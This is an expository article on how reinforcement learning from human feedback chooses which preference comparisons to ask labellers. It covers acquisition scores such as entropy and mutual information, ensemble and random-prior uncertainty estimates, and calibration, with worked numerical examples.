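# Choosing which comparisons to ask a human in reinforcement learning from human feedback, using unsupervised representations and uncertainty estimates

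## What is a preference query, and why would a learner choose its own?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. The agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body. At each step, it observes the state of the environment and chooses an action based on that state, using a rule called its policy. The environment then returns a number called the reward, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

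Somebody has to write the function that produces this number, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A rough formula based on the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour the designer didn't want. But most people can recognise a clean table, and RLHF relies on that ability. A person, the labeller, looks at two pieces of behaviour and says which is better. A neural network, the reward model, learns from many such answers to score any behaviour, and the policy trains on these scores instead of a hand-written reward.

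A preference query is a pair of behaviours that a human labeller is asked to compare. In games and robot control, the pair is two segments, which are short clips of the agent's states and actions. When the policy is a language model, the pair is usually two responses to the same prompt. A training run produces far more possible pairs than any labeller has time to compare, so the system needs a rule for choosing which to send. It can choose them at random (random querying) or pick those whose answers should improve the reward model most (active querying).

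### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues set up a loop of three processes. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the sum of predicted rewards. The system picks pairs of segments from the resulting behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. Supervised learning then refits the reward model to all the answers collected so far, and the policy trains on the updated rewards. The processes run asynchronously, so the policy keeps training while the system waits for the person's answers.

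The clips last one to two seconds. The labeller can prefer one of them, call them equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the system discards the pair. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than scores because they found that people gave much more consistent comparisons. On the simulated robots, a reward model that learned to predict comparisons also worked much better than one that learned to predict each clip's total reward, even when a program supplied the exact totals. This was probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

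### From answers to scores

To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's scores over all the steps of segment A. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

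Suppose the predicted sums are 2 for A and 1 for B. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the probability that the human prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the actual answers as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one answered query is

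loss = −[m(A) log P(A over B) + m(B) log P(B over A)]

Here, if the labeller preferred A, m(A) is 1 and m(B) is 0. If the labeller preferred B, the values are swapped, and for a tie both are one half. In the example, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, for an answer of A and −log 0.27, about 1.31, for an answer of B. B was the less likely answer, so it would change the scores more.

The formula uses only the difference between the two sums. Sums of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, so the scores have no natural zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescale them to a mean of zero and a constant spread before using them to train the policy. They also allow for careless labellers by assuming that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps predictions at 0.95.

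The choice of queries could matter because the formula can already predict some answers. An answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, and often much less. If the sums differ by 4.6, the basic formula predicts the answer with 99% confidence. If that prediction is right, the labeller has spent time on an answer that adds almost no information.

### What an answer costs

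In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query. Each simulated robot task used 700 answers and each Atari game used 5,500, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. In a footnote, they estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing the same Atari run. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further already brought diminishing returns. On those figures, designing a clever rule for choosing queries would hardly be worth the effort.

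Language models raised the cost of each comparison, because a labeller has to read two responses, which may be long or technical. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data for reward models, gives a range of 10 seconds to 5 minutes and $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The annotation took roughly nine months. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates about $1.30 per pair by dividing the crowdworker bill for a 2022 dataset by its number of samples. At that price, 5,000 comparisons cost $6,500. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert puts the cost of collecting such data well at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. He also calls collecting it one of the most opaque parts of the process, so all these unit prices are rough.

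A cheaper option is to use another language model as the labeller, which let Banerjee and colleagues generate and label a pair for one to two cents. They trained three base models on human or synthetic preferences at matched budgets, and the synthetic data did as well or better at every budget where they tried both. Human data did better only at $13,000, and then only on a test of helpfulness and for two of the three models. A language model also judged the results, so the comparison may favour synthetic labels, although the judge agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, and adding more soon stopped helping. Active querying of people therefore has to compete with cheap synthetic labels as well as with random querying, and it is probably most promising for tasks where no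 model can yet replace the human labeller.

### Choosing from a pool

Letting a learner pick its own training examples is called active learning, and the idea is much older than RLHF. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes pool-based active learning, the form that most RLHF systems use. The learner starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It trains a model, uses the model to score every example in the pool, asks for labels on the examples with the highest scores, retrains, and repeats. The rule that scores the examples is called the acquisition function. In RLHF the examples are pairs, and the set of pairs under consideration is called the candidate pool.

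Settles illustrates the possible gain with a simple classifier that has to separate 400 points from two overlapping clouds. With 30 random labels, the classifier reached 70% accuracy. With 30 labels on the points it was least sure of, mostly near the border between the clouds, it reached 90%. The gap was smaller on a real task, sorting newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey, where 30 labels gave 81% accuracy when chosen by uncertainty and 73% when chosen at random.

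Random querying is the baseline in such tests, and it is harder to beat than it sounds. A random sample covers the pool in proportion to its contents, takes no computation, and is unaffected by an early model's errors. *Baseline Methods for Active Learning*, which reports on a set of entries to an active learning competition, describes random selection as "surprisingly effective" and competitive with more complex approaches. In RLHF itself, Christiano and colleagues found that their rule for choosing queries did worse than random selection on some tasks.

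Chosen queries can be compared with random ones by their sample efficiency. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026) calls this label efficiency and gives the two standard ways to measure it: the number of labels needed to reach a given performance, or the performance reached with a given number of labels. Both come from the same learning curve, a plot of performance against labels, but they can leave very different impressions. Suppose random querying reaches 90% accuracy after 500 labels and 91% after 1,000, while active querying reaches 91% after 500. Active querying then halves the labels needed for 91% accuracy, but adds only one percentage point at 500 labels. Large percentage savings in labels therefore deserve scrutiny, especially where the curve is nearly flat.

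A learner that looks for hard cases ends up with an unrepresentative set of comparisons, and McEwen and colleagues warn that error rates measured on such a set are too high. Measuring the reward model's accuracy therefore requires a separate, random set of comparisons. The budget should include these extra comparisons, which reduce the saving.

### Uncertainty that labels can remove, and uncertainty that they cannot

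Most acquisition functions select queries by uncertainty, but not all uncertainty is worth a query. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and a dictionary can resolve it. Uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance, and no amount of study can reduce it.

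A preference query can be uncertain because the clips are nearly tied or because the reward model lacks relevant data. Two clips may show a robot walking at almost the same speed, so that ten labellers would split five to five. Or one clip may show a backflip when every answer so far has been about walking. The Bradley-Terry formula can give a probability of 0.5 in either case. An answer about the backflip could teach the reward model a good deal, while another answer about the near-tie would mostly add noise. A learner that selects queries only because their predictions are close to 0.5 will therefore use part of its query budget on near-ties. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that these are also the pairs people find hardest to judge.

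Human preference labels are noisy. When two of the researchers in Banerjee and colleagues' study independently judged the same 50 comparisons for each task, they agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. The sample is small, and some of the disagreement may reflect lasting differences in taste, which a model of each individual labeller could learn.

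The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on which features the data include. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when the data have one feature, so the labels look partly random, but separate cleanly when a second feature is added. Similarly, suppose a reward model received a robot's joint angles but not its speed. If labellers cared about speed, their answers would look like noise, and more labels would not help until someone changed the inputs.

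### Why preference queries are a special case

An archive of photographs is an easy setting for active learning because each photograph gets its own label, the archive doesn't change, and the user's goal is an accurate classifier. RLHF differs in all three respects.

Each query compares a pair of segments, and a thousand segments make 499,500 possible pairs. Christiano and colleagues rate only a sample of these, about ten for each pair they show a labeller. The labeller's answer indicates only which segment has the higher total reward, not how good either one is alone.

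The agent also produces the behaviour used in the queries, so it can influence the distribution of the data as well as decide which data should get labels (Kaufmann and colleagues). Because this behaviour changes during training, a query that is useful now may be less useful later. Early clips may show a robot flailing on the floor and later ones a robot running, and answers about flailing are of little use for judging a run. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with the game of Pong, agents whose reward model learned only from queries at the start of training sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. This is an argument for on-policy queries, which are about behaviour from the agent's current policy.

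What the user wants in the end, finally, is a good policy, and a more accurate reward model does not always provide one. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example. A robot has four moves in which to collect food for a person whose tastes it does not know, and it can ask for a rating of each item. Two routes could turn out to be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice between them depends only on the apple and the corn. A learner that aims for an accurate reward everywhere asks about all four foods, when two questions are enough. In terms of expected return, meaning the total reward a policy can expect, the difference between two policies is

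G(1) − G(2) = Σ [f1(s) − f2(s)] × r(s)

where r(s) is the reward in state s, f1(s) and f2(s) are how often each policy expects to visit it, and the sum runs over all states. Both routes visit the cherry equally often, so its reward drops out, however uncertain it may be. The example uses ratings, but the same reasoning applies to comparisons.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found a different gap between accuracy and usefulness. Accuracy is usually measured as the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, which ignores how far apart the scores are. If the responses that a language model is likely to give all receive nearly the same score, training is slow even when the reward model ranks them perfectly. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the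 average variance of these scores, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. They also proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a far less accurate one. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters fit the theory. A study of active querying that reports only the accuracy of the reward model therefore omits the most important result, which is how much the language model improves when trained with it.

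Choosing comparisons well under these conditions requires both an estimate of epistemic uncertainty and a learned representation of behaviour. The uncertainty estimate identifies comparisons that the reward model cannot yet predict because it has too little data. Christiano and colleagues got a crude estimate by training an ensemble of three reward models on different random samples of the answers and looking for pairs on which the three disagreed. The representation turns each segment or response into a vector of features, so that similar behaviours have nearby vectors. A network can learn it from the agent's plentiful unlabelled behaviour. Suppose a robot stumbles in the same way in forty clips. Comparisons involving any of the forty may be rated highly uncertain, although a single answer would settle most of them, and the learner needs a measure of similarity to detect the repetition.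 It still needs the uncertainty estimate, because a learner that only spread its queries over every kind of behaviour would keep asking about kinds that the reward model already ranks correctly.

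## How is a candidate query scored?

Most acquisition functions for preference queries use an ensemble of reward models. Each member predicts how likely the labeller is to prefer the first clip of a pair, and the acquisition function combines these predictions into one score. Two common scores, entropy and mutual information, can rank the same pairs very differently, mainly because of how they treat near-ties.

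### Five scores from the same predictions

Let p(k) be the probability, according to member k, that the labeller prefers the first clip. Let K be the number of members and M the mean of their predictions. The variance measures how widely the predictions spread around the mean:

variance = (1/K) Σ [p(k) − M]²

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is, in bits. For an answer with two possible values, one of which has probability p, it is

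h(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

The binary entropy h(p) is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The entropy score is h(M), where M is the mean prediction.

Mutual information subtracts something from that entropy. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, introduced it under the name Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. For an ensemble it is

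mutual information = h(M) − (1/K) Σ h(p(k))

or the entropy of the mean minus the mean of the entropies.

The variation ratio is 1 − max(M, 1 − M), the predicted probability of the less likely answer. With only two possible answers, it always ranks pairs in the same order as h(M), since both depend only on how far M is from 0.5.

For vote entropy, each member votes for the clip it predicts will win. If v of the K members vote for the first clip, the score is h(v/K). Truong's lecture slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, contrast this with the entropy of the mean, which uses the members' probabilities without rounding them to votes.

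The table gives all five scores for three pairs and an ensemble of four, with entropies in bits.

| Pair | Predictions | Mean | Variance | Entropy of the mean | Mean of the entropies | Mutual information | Variation ratio | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | no clear votes |
| B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.203 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |
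| C | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.013 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |

For pair A, all four members predict that the labeller is about equally likely to choose either clip, so an answer can't distinguish between them. For pair B, two members predict one clip with near certainty and two predict the other, so either answer will be strong evidence against half the ensemble. For pair C, all four predict that the labeller will choose the first clip, but with different probabilities.

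### How entropy wastes labels on near-ties

The entropy of the mean is 1 bit for both A and B, because averaging discards the individual predictions. Suppose the candidate pool holds 90 near-ties like A and 10 disputed pairs like B, and the learner can ask ten questions. Entropy ranks all 100 pairs equally, so on average the learner asks about nine near-ties and one disputed pair. Mutual information selects all ten disputed pairs. If the disputed pairs had a mean of 0.45 instead of 0.5, their entropy would fall to 0.99 bit and every near-tie would rank above them, so the learner would ask about none of them.

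Collecting answers may not stop entropy sampling from choosing near-ties. If the labeller's choice on a near-tie is effectively a coin toss, the predicted probability stays close to 0.5 and similar pairs rank highest again in the next round. Houlsby and colleagues cite toy demonstrations in which entropy sampling repeatedly queried points near the boundary between two classes, or in noisy regions. Entropy sampling came from problems where every measurement is equally noisy, so the noise doesn't affect the ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, answers are noisiest when the two clips have equal scores, which is also when entropy is highest.

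Vote entropy has a similar weakness. If the predictions for pair A shifted slightly, to 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51, the vote would split two against two and the score would jump to its maximum of 1 bit, although the mutual information would be only about 0.0003 bits.

Some systems use the mean of the entropies as the score. This ranks these three pairs in the order A, C, B, which is the reverse of their ranking by mutual information.

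### Why mutual information isolates epistemic uncertainty

BALD starts from a direct statement of what a learner wants, which is the answer that should remove the most uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. Write θ for the parameters, D for the answers collected so far and y for the next answer. The expected reduction in uncertainty is

information gain = H(θ | D) − E[H(θ | y, D)]

where H is entropy and E is the average over the possible answers.

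This is hard to compute directly. A neural network has thousands of parameters or more, and the entropy of a distribution over all of them is usually intractable. The learner would also have to update that distribution for each possible answer to each candidate, which means 1,000 updates for 500 pairs.

Houlsby and colleagues avoid both problems with a standard identity. The joint uncertainty about θ and y is the same whichever of them the learner finds out first. Leaving out D, which appears in every term, and writing H(θ | y) for the uncertainty about θ that should remain on average once y is known,

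H(y) + H(θ | y) = H(θ) + H(y | θ)

and therefore

H(θ) − H(θ | y) = H(y) − H(y | θ)

The left-hand side is the information gain, and the right-hand side contains only entropies of a two-way answer, which are easy to compute. For an ensemble, H(y) is the entropy of the mean prediction. The mean of the members' entropies estimates H(y | θ), the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the parameters were known.

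The two sides agree for pair B. If we treat the four members as equally likely hypotheses, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which one is right. If the labeller prefers the first clip, Bayes' rule changes their probabilities from 0.25 each to 0.025, 0.025, 0.475 and 0.475. This distribution has an entropy of 1.29 bits, and by symmetry so does the one that follows the opposite answer. Either answer therefore removes 0.71 bit, which is the mutual information in the table. For pair A, the four probabilities stay at 0.25 whichever clip the labeller prefers.

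The entropy of the mean measures total uncertainty about the answer. The mean of the entropies measures the aleatoric part, which would remain even if the learner had the right parameters. Subtracting it from the total leaves the epistemic part. The score is only as reliable as the ensemble. If all four members make the same mistake, their predictions agree and the score is close to zero.

Christiano and colleagues allow for careless labellers, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. Even an obvious comparison then has 0.29 bit of noise, so an answer can carry at most 0.71 bit of information, and no pair can score higher than B.

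Houlsby and colleagues derived the score for classification, then extended it to preferences by treating each pair as a single input whose label depends on the difference between two hidden values. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) uses the same formula to choose which two outcomes a person should compare, to learn how that person weighs several objectives.

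### Variance and mutual information in practice

Variance also gives pair A a score of zero, and it ranks the three pairs in the same order as mutual information. But mutual information gives more weight to disagreement between confident members. Suppose two members predict 0.01 and 0.09 for one pair, and 0.46 and 0.54 for another. The variance is 0.0016 in both cases, but the mutual information is about 0.028 bit for the first pair and 0.005 bit for the second. The first pair scores higher because the labeller's answers to it should be less noisy.

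This refinement has had no clear effect on results so far. Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, found no significant differences between entropy, mutual information, variation ratios and the standard deviation of the predictions on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared ensemble disagreement with mutual information when choosing queries from a fixed archive of behaviour. They selected five tasks on which an uninformative reward clearly hurt performance. Disagreement scored higher on three of them and mutual information on two. On a scale where 100 is the performance with the true reward, disagreement scored 86 and mutual information 71 in one maze, while in a simulated kitchen disagreement scored 105 and mutual information 159. These scores are averages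 over only three runs. The simulated labeller also always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so mutual information had little chance to benefit from avoiding noisy answers.

A result in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, seems to contradict the case against asking about near-ties. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot with 2,000 queries to a simulated labeller that answered "equally preferable" whenever the true rewards of two clips were close. Choosing queries by ensemble variance or entropy produced more of these answers than the other selection methods did, yet the robot earned higher returns.

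The likely explanation is that a tie is informative when the reward model did not predict it. In pair B, an answer of "equal" would show that all four members were too confident, and training on it would pull the two clips' scores together. The labeller in this test also reported ties reliably, whereas one that had to pick a side would have answered at random. Christiano and colleagues note that ties give their reward model significant information as long as they are not too common. Asking about near-ties is therefore most wasteful when the reward model already predicts them and the labeller has no way to report them.

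### The 2017 selection procedure

Christiano and colleagues used variance, with an ensemble of three reward models and ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed. Suppose the system needs 50 new comparisons:

1. It samples 500 random pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour.
2. Each of the three reward models adds up its scores over both clips in every pair and predicts which clip the labeller will prefer. This makes 1,500 predictions.
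3. For each pair, the system computes the variance of the three predictions.
4. It sends the labeller the 50 pairs with the highest variance.

Later researchers have interpreted step 3 in two ways. Clarke interprets the predictions as probabilities, while Shin and colleagues interpret them as votes, which makes the variance f(1 − f) when a fraction f of the members vote for the first clip. The difference is large for an ensemble of three. The vote can only be unanimous, with a variance of 0, or two against one, with a variance of 2/9, so all split pairs tie for first place. The variance of the probabilities is 0.109 for predictions of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, but 0.002 for predictions of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.55, even though both sets give a two-to-one vote.

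The procedure can only find the best pairs in its random sample. Clarke suggests that a factor of ten may be too small if the informative behaviour is rare. For instance, if a robot does something important in one of every 1,000 clips, a sample of 100 pairs has only an 18% chance of including it.

The procedure also picks many pairs at once, and several of them may provide much the same information. Taking the few pairs with the highest mutual information has this problem too. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that the original mutual-information method was meant to pick one example at a time and retrain the model after each one.

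Christiano and colleagues call their rule a "crude approximation" to the uncertainty in the reward model. They say a learner would ideally choose queries by their expected value of information, which they left to future work.

### What an answer is worth to the policy

The expected value of information is the improvement in the final result that a learner can expect from an answer. If G is the total reward of a policy, it is

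value of a query = Σ P(y) × [best expected G after answer y] − [best expected G now]

where the sum runs over the possible answers.

Suppose one route is worth 10 points for certain, and a second is worth either 14 or 4 with equal probability. Without further information, the robot should take the first route. If a query reveals the second route's value, the robot can collect 14 points half the time and 10 otherwise, an average of 12, so the query is worth 2 points. If the second route is instead worth either 9 or 3, the answer still carries one bit of information, but the robot will take the first route in any case, so the query is worth nothing. Variance, entropy and mutual information do not account for whether the answer would change the robot's choice.

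The obstacle is the amount of computation this value requires. In RLHF, finding the best policy after each possible answer means running reinforcement learning again, so 500 candidate pairs would require 1,000 training runs. Houlsby and colleagues say that methods that minimise expected losses generally require a lot of computation, and that the model's eventual use may be unknown in advance. A score based on information can be computed without knowing that use, which is more of an advantage for a general-purpose reward model than for one that will train a single policy.

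Lindner and colleagues' method draws several reward functions that fit the answers so far and trains a policy for each. It picks the two policies whose difference in expected return is most uncertain, then chooses the query whose answer has the highest mutual information with that difference. They considered choosing queries to identify the best policy, but this could waste queries on policies that perform almost equally well. The large-scale version keeps a fixed set of policies and updates them regularly, because training new ones from scratch after every answer would take too much computation.

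Different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged, and queries that distinguish between such functions don't help the agent. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the designer define when two reward functions count as similar, and derives the acquisition function from that definition.

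### Deductions from earlier answers

Clarke also objects that disagreement scores may not account for what the learner can deduce by transitivity. Suppose a labeller has already preferred clip X to clip Y. If they then prefer Y to a new clip Z, the learner can deduce that they would prefer X to Z. Comparing two unrelated clips would not allow this deduction.

However, the query gives the extra label only if the labeller prefers Y to Z, since X must then also beat Z. If the labeller prefers Z to Y, the order of X and Z remains open. If the labeller makes no errors and all orderings of the three clips were equally likely at the start, three equally likely orderings remain after X beats Y, and Y beats Z in only one of them. The query therefore settles 1.33 comparisons on average, against 1 for an unrelated pair. But its answer is easier to predict, so it provides 0.92 bits of information, against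 1 bit for the unrelated pair.

Whether mutual information undervalues the linked query depends on what the learner needs. Counting bits slightly favours the unrelated pair, while counting settled comparisons favours the linked one. Neither count reflects which comparisons matter to the policy. The deduction follows automatically from the reward model's scoring, because each clip gets a total score and an ensemble member that scores X above Y and Y above Z must also score X above Z.

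### Questions people can answer

A query can be informative in theory and still be too hard to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast it should reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second considered equally likely at first. If queries are chosen to halve the range, the person may have to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but nobody could reliably tell the two movements apart.

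Volume removal, the rule in this example, picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidate reward functions. For two clips, its score is 2M(1 − M). Like entropy, this score depends only on the mean prediction M, so it is the same for pairs A and B. Bıyık and colleagues show that two identical clips get the highest possible score, although comparing them teaches the robot nothing. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for queries usually stops at a more useful one before it reaches this optimum.

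Mutual information favours questions that the robot can't predict but the person can answer confidently. It needs no separate term for easiness, because the mean of the entropies already measures the person's expected uncertainty. In simulations of four tasks, including driving and reaching with a robot arm, mutual information learned the reward faster than volume removal and produced fewer wrong answers. Bıyık and colleagues also tested both methods with people, 15 on two simulated tasks and 12 on a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants rated the mutual information questions as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, where they also saw the resulting behaviour, they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

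In the simulations, mutual information produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, and the study with people did not include random questions. The reward functions were weighted sums of a few features that the researchers had chosen, which are much easier to learn than a neural network reward function.

Another remedy is to let people say that two options are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues add this answer to the choice model, along with a parameter for the smallest difference a person can notice. At the value they used, the probability of "about equal" is 46% when the two rewards are the same and 10% when they differ by 3. Simulated users made fewer mistakes with this option, and both methods learned faster.

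Bıyık and colleagues suggest, for future research, favouring easy questions more strongly by giving the mean of the entropies extra weight. This can favour uninformative questions, because the easiest questions are often ones whose answers the learner already knows. If the weight is doubled, pair C scores 0.81 − 1.52 = −0.71. A pair for which all four members predict 0.95 scores 0.29 − 0.57, or about −0.29, and so ranks above C. With the original weight, C would rank higher, because its mutual information is 0.05 bit and the other pair's is zero.

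A better reason to prefer easy questions is that they save time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's mutual information, which can reflect how long the answer takes, and stop asking when every remaining query's penalty exceeds its information. They prove that this stopping rule is optimal for a learner maximising information minus penalty. A simpler rule would be to divide information by time. A 0.7-bit query that takes a minute to answer yields 42 bits per hour, while a 0.4-bit query that takes ten seconds yields 144.

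All these calculations rely on a model of how people choose. In the Bradley-Terry model, a question is hard only if the two rewards are close, but real questions can be hard for other reasons. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to expect many "can't tell" answers in a pendulum task, because the pendulum was often off the side of the screen. They also suspected that short clips of the game Qbert were confusing, and their agent failed to learn to beat its first level from human answers. An ensemble could disagree strongly about such clips and give them high scores, which would waste the labeller's time. To avoid this, a learner would have to predict both which clips people can judge and which ones they prefer.

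## How can a neural reward model report its own uncertainty?

A single reward model gives one predicted probability for each pair. Calculating variance or mutual information requires several predictions, from reward models that all fit the answers so far but can differ on other pairs. In Bayesian statistics, these models would be samples from the posterior, the probability distribution over the network's parameters given the data. Computing the posterior exactly is intractable even for small networks, so researchers approximate it.

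### Ensembles trained on resampled answers

The usual approximation is an ensemble of K copies of the reward model, each starting from different random weights and training on a different random sample of the answers. This resampling, called the bootstrap, estimates how much a result would change if the data had been slightly different. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave each answer a weight of either 2 or 0 in each copy's training, with equal probability. Suppose 40 answers concern walking and one concerns a backflip. Each copy trains on about 20 of the walking answers, so the copies should agree about walking. Only about half of the copies train on the backflip answer, so the copies' predictions about backflips should vary.

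An ensemble of K networks needs K times as much training computation and memory as a single network. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) note in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that this often limits practical ensembles to ten members or fewer.

### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout, originally designed to prevent overfitting, switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. To estimate uncertainty, the learner also leaves dropout on when it makes predictions. It runs the same pair through the network, say, 100 times, with different units off each time, and treats the results as the predictions of 100 ensemble members. This requires training only one network.

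The spread of these predictions can be a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They also worked out a simple case, in which a linear network of d units estimates an average and each unit stays on with probability p:

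spread / mean = √[(1 − p) / (d × p)]

With 100 units and p = 0.5, the ratio of the spread to the mean is 0.1. If the network's mean estimate is 5, the spread is 0.5, whether it has trained on ten measurements or ten thousand.

Active querying only ranks candidates, so a spread that was too wide everywhere would do no harm by itself. But in this formula the spread grows with the size of the prediction, so a learner that used it could choose candidates with large predictions over those that show unfamiliar behaviour.

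### How fixed random priors keep members apart

Ensembles have a different weakness, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer show with eleven data points on a line. The first ten have the value zero and the last has a positive value. An ordinary ensemble fitted all the points and showed almost no uncertainty, even far from the data. Bootstrapping helped to the right of the last point, because some members trained without the positive value. On the left, the points in every resample were all zero, so every member predicted zero however far the input was from the data.

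The same thing can happen with preferences. If labellers have always preferred the faster of two clips, every resample contains that pattern, and all the members may predict that faster is better even at speeds where the robot would fall over.

The remedy is to add a second network to each member, with random weights that training never changes. This network is called a prior function because it represents the member's predictions before it has any data. The member's output is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts only the first network so that the sum fits the answers.

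Suppose the answers so far imply that clip A should outscore clip B by 1. In one member, the prior gives a gap of 0.4, so the trainable network learns to add 0.6. In another, the prior gives −0.7, so the trainable network learns to add 1.7. Both members now have a total gap of 1 and predict that the labeller will prefer A with probability 0.73. For a new pair, unlike any labelled so far, the two priors give gaps of −0.8 and 0.5, which the trainable networks have not learned to cancel. If they still added 0.6 and 1.7, the total gaps would be −0.2 and 2.2, and the predictions would be 0.45 and 0.90. The members disagree about the new pair until the labeller answers it and they are trained on the answer.

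For linear models with Gaussian noise, the method produces exact samples from the posterior if each ensemble member also trains on labels with added random noise. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, and the designer must choose the size of the priors. On a task of swinging up a pole, where the agent learned from rewards instead of human answers, only the ensemble with priors earned a positive reward. The agent settled too early on keeping still when the priors were small, and the effect of large priors took longer to fade.

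A related technique penalises each ensemble member for moving away from its own random starting weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models, includes this penalty in its ensembles. In the 2018 experiments, additive priors worked significantly better than this penalty, at least in reinforcement learning.

### Many heads on one network

Training a full copy of a large language model for each ensemble member would take a lot of compute. A more efficient design shares most of the network, called the backbone, and trains many small output networks, called heads, on the features it computes. The backbone processes each response once, and each head then needs little extra computation. For example, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 heads with fixed random priors, which together add less than 5% to the number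 of parameters.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* generalises this idea. An epistemic neural network has an extra input z, drawn at random, and the variation of its output with z represents epistemic uncertainty. In an ensemble of heads, z is simply the number of the head. The paper also introduces the epinet, a small network for which z is a list of random numbers:

output(x, z) = base(x) + learned(features of x, z) + prior(features of x, z)

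Each value of z gives a different function, so one small network can replace many heads. Training the epinet doesn't change the features it receives from the base network. The designers found that this made the models more reliable on new data, and it also lets people add an epinet to an already trained network.

### How to test an uncertainty estimate

A common test is calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with how often the predictions come true. Among pairs for which the reward model gives one option an 80% chance, labellers should choose that option about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error sorts n predictions into bins by their probability and averages the gaps:

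error = Σ (number in bin / n) × |share correct in bin − mean prediction in bin|

Suppose a model predicts 0.6 for 50 pairs and is right about 30 of them, then predicts 0.9 for another 50 and is right about 40. Its accuracy matches its prediction in the first group and falls 0.1 short in the second, so its calibration error, averaged over all 100 pairs, is 0.05.

A well-calibrated estimate isn't necessarily useful for choosing queries. A model that predicts 0.5 for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the test includes each pair in both orders, but it can't rank candidate queries. Calibration also doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

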